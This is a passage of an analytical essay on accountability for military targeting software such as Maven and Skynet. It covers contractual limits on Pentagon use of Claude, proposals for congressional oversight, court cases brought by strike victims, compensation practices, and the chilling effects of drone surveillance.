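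Anthropic's terms were a weak check even before the dispute. They were only contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. They also didn't prohibit decision support. As long as a person approved each target, the Pentagon could presumably use Claude to summarise target files or rank targets without breaking the terms. So the terms wouldn't have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, even if Claude had contributed to it.

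### The case for secrecy

Governments have good reasons to hide some details of targeting software. If militants learned that switching off a phone raises the score the software gives them, they could leave it on at another house. An army that knew which camouflage nets make a detector less accurate would buy more of them. A report on a single strike might expose an informer or reveal how much detail a satellite can capture.

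These reasons apply to some facts more than others.

| Fact | What an enemy could do with it | Who could have it at little risk |
|---|---|---|
| The features and threshold | Change behaviour to stay below the threshold | Inspectors with clearance |
| Error rates by terrain and weather | Move when and where the software works badly | Inspectors and committees |
| When someone last checked a building that the military has already bombed | Very little | The public, in most cases |
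| Whether software helped to choose a target | Little from one strike, more from hundreds | Committees for each strike, the public as a yearly total |

The last row shows why governments worry even about details that seem harmless. If the Pentagon published whether each strike used software, an enemy could compare the strikes that did with those that didn't and work out what the software looks for. A yearly total would reveal much less, but it wouldn't help a family that wants to know about one strike.

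The need to keep facts from an enemy is a weaker reason to withhold them from inspectors and committee members with clearance, although each additional reader adds some risk of a leak. But secrecy is also risky for the military. Deeks argues in Just Security that it encourages sloppiness and groupthink. In her book, she gives the example of the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin incident, when the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. She thinks Congress would probably not have given President Johnson such broad authority for war if more officials and lawmakers had known the truth.

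### Deeks's remedies

Deeks accepts that the government will use AI for national security, and doesn't propose making everything public. Her most ambitious idea is a framework statute for high-risk systems, modelled on the covert action law. Under that law, the president must approve each covert action in writing and inform the intelligence committees. A similar law for AI could require a senior official to sign off on each targeting system, its test results and its permitted uses.

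This would make it clear who had accepted the risk. But a president can approve covert actions individually because there are few of them, while Maven can process thousands of targets a day and its developers often change its models. The law would therefore have to apply to systems and major updates rather than individual strikes. It would also have to define carefully what it covers, since the covert action law exempts "traditional" military activities and the Pentagon could argue that choosing targets is one.

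If Congress can't agree on such a statute, Deeks wants it to at least require regular reports on national security AI. Congress already receives reports on offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence surveillance. In the defence act for 2025, it ordered annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Extending that requirement to decision-support systems would be a modest change. The reports could list each system, its error rates, and the number of strikes that used it. Their quality would depend on the logs the military keeps, and Minab shows that officials may still delay an embarrassing report.

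A joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff would give members the kind of technical advice that the Office of Technology Assessment provided until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The staff could tell members which questions to ask, such as whether "90 per cent accurate" refers to the people the software flagged. But they couldn't make the Pentagon answer without support from the party in control.

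Deeks also wants government lawyers to help decide, before engineers build a model, whether it suits the task and which data it should use. This would directly address the shift of power to engineers. She proposes an interagency review of high-risk tools, modelled on the procedures that Presidents Obama and Biden set up for targeted killings. The executive could create this review without Congress, but the next president could abolish it just as easily.

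Foreign allies are another possible check, because they share intelligence and often use the same software. NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, so officers from other countries can learn some of its faults for themselves. Allies can also refuse to cooperate. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered the American strikes on them illegal, but the strikes continued.

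## What affected people can find out, challenge and recover

A journalist who fears he is on a target list, or a family whose son died in a strike, can't attend a closed committee hearing. To get redress, they have to learn whether software was involved, obtain evidence, find a court or claims office that will hear them, and secure a correction or a payment. Most people who have tried were stopped by obstacles that predate the software.

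### Learning whether software was involved

Nobody tells people that an intelligence agency has scored them. Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the Al Jazeera bureau chief who received Skynet's highest score, found out from leaked slides. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist in rebel-held Syria, had no document and inferred that his own government was trying to kill him because five air strikes narrowly missed him in the summer of 2016.

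After a federal judge ruled in 2014 that the procedure for challenging the No Fly List was unconstitutional, the United States government began telling Americans who had been refused boarding whether they were on the list, and sometimes why. Being on a target list is more dangerous, but an objection to notifying people about one is that a real militant who asked would learn that he should hide. If the government answered only people who weren't listed, anyone who got no answer could infer that they were.

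Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that operational security may not prevent governments from releasing relevant information once an operation is over. It recommends that they try to publish the age, identity and affiliation of the intended targets of a strike.

On 29 August 2012 an American drone strike in the village of Khashamir killed two relatives of Faisal bin Ali Jaber, a Yemeni engineer. They were his brother-in-law Salem, an imam, and his nephew Waleed, a policeman. According to E-International Relations' *Death by Data*, Salem had just preached against al-Qaeda, and three young strangers had come to the village and demanded to speak to him. The strike killed them too. Jaber went to the United States in 2013 to speak to Congress and meet officials, but nobody explained the strike to him. Leaked information later showed that American officials had known soon after the strike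 that Salem and Waleed were civilians.

In 2016 the Obama administration published its first count of civilian deaths in such strikes. It estimated that the strikes had killed 64 to 117 non-combatants in almost eight years, while independent estimates ranged from 207 to 801. The count gave no dates or places, so Jaber couldn't tell whether it included his relatives.

It is still unknown whether software helped to select the men in Khashamir. According to E-International Relations, this was probably a signature strike, based on behaviour rather than identity. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said in 2014 that the United States kills people "based on metadata", meaning records such as who called whom and from where. But an analyst watching drone video could also have become suspicious of three strangers meeting an imam.

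### What investigators can establish from outside

Outside investigators can often reconstruct what happened on the ground. They work out where a video was filmed by matching a minaret or a bend in the road to a satellite image, and estimate the time from the shadows. They compare the crater and metal fragments with those left by known weapons, and some fragments carry a manufacturer's code. Neighbours, hospital staff and burial records help to identify the dead.

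This can be enough to disprove an official account. After the 2021 strike in Kabul, New York Times reporters did so with the help of security camera footage of Zemari Ahmadi filling water containers at his office.

Investigators find it harder to establish who fired when several air forces use similar weapons. Witnesses may not know that a neighbour belonged to an armed group, or may not want to admit it. Investigators therefore tend to be more certain that a strike killed a particular man than that he was a civilian.

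Official records can fill some of these gaps, but they take years to obtain. Azmat Khan, a reporter for The New York Times, used freedom of information requests and lawsuits to get more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's assessments of alleged civilian casualties. She then visited nearly 100 of the sites and found deaths that the military had missed or dismissed.

None of these methods can show what a model contributed, because a missile leaves the same crater whether a person or a program proposed the target. The public's knowledge of software's role in particular strikes has come from insiders, through official statements, interviews and leaks.

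### Two cases in American courts

American courts can refuse to decide a "political question", one they think the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. Its owners sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington refused to decide whether the attack was justified (D.C. Circuit, 2010).

That ruling determined the outcome of *Jaber v. United States*. Jaber's family asked for an apology and a declaration that the strike was unlawful, but no money. In 2017 the appeals court unanimously rejected the case. Justia's *Bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017) summarises the decision as saying that judges should not second-guess the executive's view that American interests required a particular military action.

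Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote the court's opinion and criticised the result in a separate concurrence. She wrote that the theory behind the political question doctrine "often does not correspond with reality". She called congressional oversight a "joke" and, in a passage quoted by the lawyer Marjorie Cohn, asked, "if judges will not check this outsized power, then who will?"

Loeb (2017), in *The DC Circuit Refuses to Adjudicate TVPA Claim*, accepts that the ruling followed precedent but thinks the court should have decided the family's claim under the Torture Victim Protection Act, which lets people sue over extrajudicial killings. The family might still have lost, since the Act covers people acting under the authority of a foreign nation, but they would at least have had a decision on the law.

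Zaidan and Kareem sued together in March 2017 to get their names off the list of people the United States may kill. They first had to establish standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In June 2018 Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claims because she found it too speculative to infer from his appearance on a Skynet list that he was on the kill list, according to Midpage's *Zaidan v. Trump*.

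The government had argued that the list was exclusively a matter for the executive, but Collyer let Kareem pursue his three constitutional claims. One was that due process entitled him to notice and a chance to challenge his listing. She dismissed his other three claims as political questions.

Kareem then asked for evidence of whether the United States had targeted him and why, what process it had used, and whether it had been behind the five strikes. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security. After reading secret declarations, Collyer concluded that the answers could expose intelligence sources and help people evade capture. She dismissed the case in September 2019 because it couldn't proceed without that information.

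On appeal, the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Cheri Haspel* (2021) that Kareem lacked standing because he hadn't plausibly alleged that any of the strikes was American and aimed at him. The court didn't reach the question of secrecy. Kareem's best evidence was the third strike, which destroyed his colleagues' vehicle and flipped over the pickup he was sitting in. He alleged that the missile was a Hellfire launched from a drone, but his lawyer conceded that nobody could yet know this "with any kind of certainty".

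The judges thought Syrian government forces or their allies were more likely than the United States to have carried out the strikes, because Kareem's news organisation reported the rebels' views, two of the strikes hit its office, and the Syrian government had often killed journalists. That was a reasonable inference from the public evidence. But the best evidence of whether the United States had fired at Kareem was in American records, which he couldn't get until he showed that it probably had. Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit* reports that the Supreme Court later refused, without giving a reason, to hear his case.

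### The German ruling on Ramstein

Jaber and his relatives also sued Germany, because American drone operations depend on Ramstein, a US air base there. DW's *US drone war* (2025) explains that the curvature of the Earth prevents a direct radio link between the United States and Yemen. A pilot's commands therefore go by fibre-optic cable to Ramstein, where a satellite station relays them.

In 2019 a court in Münster ordered the German government to make sure this use of the base complied with international law. A higher court reversed the order in 2020, and on 15 July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint.

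The Constitutional Court accepted that Germany may have to protect foreigners abroad from another state. *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (Frau and Brunner, 2026) sets out the two conditions for this duty. The case must have a sufficient connection to German state authority, and there must be a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate rules that protect life. In judging that danger, the court gives considerable weight to the German government's view of the law if that view is tenable. The court found the American interpretation tenable and saw no serious danger of systematic violations.

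Andreas Schüller, a lawyer for the family, was disappointed but told DW that future victims might be able to use the ruling. They would struggle to prove that violations were systematic, because a family usually knows about only one strike. The court will consider reports by human rights organisations and decisions of international courts. A targeting program's error rate might also help, since the same fault could recur in every strike that used the program. However, families have no way to obtain the error rate.

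Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) criticises the court for not reviewing the government's view of international law more fully. In February 2026 the court applied the Ramstein reasoning when it refused to hear a complaint about arms exports to Israel. In *German Federal Constitutional Court dismisses constitutional complaint against arms exports to Israel*, the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, which had supported the Yemeni family, objected that the state's duty to protect usually gives individuals no claim to specific measures.

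### Claims and payments

A family can struggle to get compensation even if the military admits its mistake. The US Foreign Claims Act pays for harm such as a road accident with an army lorry, but not for harm caused by combat. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, that killed civilians. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2016 that their relatives had no right to compensation from the state. Israel exempts itself from liability for combat, and in 2022 its Supreme Court upheld a law that also bars most other claims by residents of Gaza.

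Additional Protocol I requires a party to a conflict to pay compensation, where appropriate, if it breaks the rules. Chatham House notes that some commentators think this gives individual victims a right to compensation, but the other common view is that only their state can claim it.

Most American payments are therefore voluntary and involve no admission of legal fault. Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for them from 2020, but the Pentagon reported making none that year. The amounts vary widely. The military paid about $6,000 for each person killed in the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz. The family of Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker killed by an American drone while al-Qaeda held him hostage in Pakistan, received about €1.2 million.

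In 2014 a Yemeni security official gave one of Jaber's relatives a bag containing $100,000 in sequentially marked notes. The official said the money came from the United States but refused to put this in writing, and the offer came with no explanation. The family of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student killed in Iraq, has a letter of condolence but no American money.

A payment also doesn't correct the data that led to the strike. If software flagged a man because of his phone number, it could next flag a brother who keeps the phone. These procedures don't require the military to correct the record, or to tell the family if it does.

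### Which obstacles come from the software

| Step | Obstacles that predate the software | What software adds |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the reason for a strike | The attacker denies the strike or won't explain it | Even officials may not know whether a program proposed the target |
| Getting evidence | Secrecy, and places that investigators can't reach | The evidence includes a score, threshold and model version that nobody may have stored |
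| Finding a court | Political questions, standing, state secrets and combat exemptions | Very little so far, since these cases ended before a judge examined any model |
| Obtaining correction or payment | Payment is voluntary and the amount is arbitrary | The same faulty data may put other people at risk |

A model that anyone could understand would therefore not have changed the outcome for Jaber. It wouldn't have helped Kareem either unless the government had disclosed whether the model had flagged him. Opacity would matter more if a court ever allowed such a case to proceed, because the judge would then have to decide whether relying on the software was reasonable.

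### Why a challenge to surveillance succeeded in Baltimore

In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled against an aerial surveillance programme. For six months in 2020, a company's planes photographed about 90 per cent of Baltimore every second for up to 12 hours a day. Each person appeared as a single dot, but police could trace a dot's movements back from the scene of a shooting. They kept the images for 45 days.

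A community group and two residents sued. The court decided by eight votes to seven that the programme probably violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The majority reasoned that a record of someone's movements over several days can reveal where they live, worship and spend the night, even if the images don't show their face. A dissenting judge argued that coarse daytime images revealed much less than phone location records.

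The plaintiffs knew about the programme because the police had announced it and published the contract. In 2016 the same company had flown over Baltimore for months before a journalist revealed the flights, and no resident could have sued until then. The plaintiffs didn't have to prove that the planes had singled them out, because the cameras recorded nearly everyone outdoors. They lived in the United States, relied on a constitutional right, and were challenging a police programme rather than a military decision.

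Kareem was also an American with a constitutional claim, so the comparison suggests that knowing about a programme matters a great deal. Two cases about the National Security Agency support this. In February 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Amnesty International and others lacked standing to challenge the agency's surveillance because their fear of it was speculative. That June, Edward Snowden leaked an order requiring a phone company to hand over all its customers' call records. Other plaintiffs could now show that the agency had collected their records, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the programme was illegal.

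But knowing what happened doesn't guarantee a remedy. Jaber's case failed even though the judges assumed that the United States had carried out the strike. The plaintiffs in Baltimore won, but the city had already ended the flights, so the ruling's main practical effect was to stop the police from using the images they still had.

### Effects on people who are never struck

People who think a drone is watching may change how they live, even if no missile ever comes near them. *Living Under Drones* (2012), by law clinics at Stanford and New York University, draws on more than 130 interviews, including 69 with people from North Waziristan in Pakistan who had survived or witnessed strikes, lost relatives or lived under the drones. They described avoiding funerals and meetings of tribal elders. Some parents kept their children out of school. One humanitarian organisation told its staff to wait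 six hours before going to a strike site, in case there was a second strike.

These interviews are good evidence that such fears existed but can't show how common they were. A Pakistani legal charity that represents victims arranged most of the interviews with local people, and Reprieve, which campaigns against drone strikes, suggested the research. The researchers couldn't enter North Waziristan, so the interviewees had to travel to them. The research also didn't include a similar area without drones for comparison, and people in North Waziristan had reason to fear the Taliban and the Pakistani army as well.

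Fear of drones can also have military benefits. In a letter that American forces found in his house, Osama bin Laden advised his followers in Waziristan to move only on cloudy days. Militants who can't meet anyone or use a phone are less able to organise an attack, but the same restrictions make it harder for teachers to organise a school.

Opaque software could make the fear worse, because people who don't know exactly what counts as suspicious may give up many harmless activities to be safe. Some of their precautions could even make them look more suspicious. For example, a man might turn off his phone because he fears a drone, but the Skynet slides list that as a sign of a courier.

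Henning Lahmann, who teaches law at Leiden University, thinks such systems also do political harm. In *Self-determination in the age of algorithmic warfare* (2025), he describes the surveillance that supplies data to Israel's military software. The Israeli military says it uses balloons and drones to watch all of Gaza at all times. In the West Bank it uses cameras with facial recognition, and Israeli intelligence also monitors Palestinians' online activity and collects phone locations.

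One use of this data is to detect "anomalous behaviour". To recognise an anomaly, software needs a record of what is normal, so it has to collect data on people nobody suspects. Lahmann argues that the law of war helps to justify this, because an army that has to distinguish fighters from civilians can claim it needs to watch everyone to do so.

Lahmann then argues that the right to self-determination includes a right to act together politically. Drawing on the political thinkers Rosa Luxemburg and Hannah Arendt, he holds that such action must be able to arise spontaneously. If hundreds of people gathered in a square after an arrest without planning to, a program that has learned from past behaviour could flag the crowd just because it is unusual. People who expect this may stay at home. He concludes that using such systems violates the Palestinians' collective right to self-determination,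 and that privacy law is the wrong tool for the problem.

Lahmann's account of anomaly detection is plausible, but his argument is mainly philosophical, and he doesn't measure whether Palestinians protest less because of the software. Its effect would be hard to separate from that of checkpoints, arrests and bombing. He also says that Israel's occupation violates the right to self-determination regardless of the technology. Other lawyers could accept that surveillance discourages protest without agreeing that self-determination protects spontaneity in particular.

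Israel says it needs surveillance to detect threats before they materialise. The attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad killed about 1,139 people and took around 250 hostages, shows how serious those threats are. That attack succeeded despite some of the most intensive surveillance in the world, though the surveillance may have prevented others that the public never heard about. The evidence of how many, if any, it prevented is secret, so Palestinians who live under the cameras can't check whether the benefit is as large as Israel claims.
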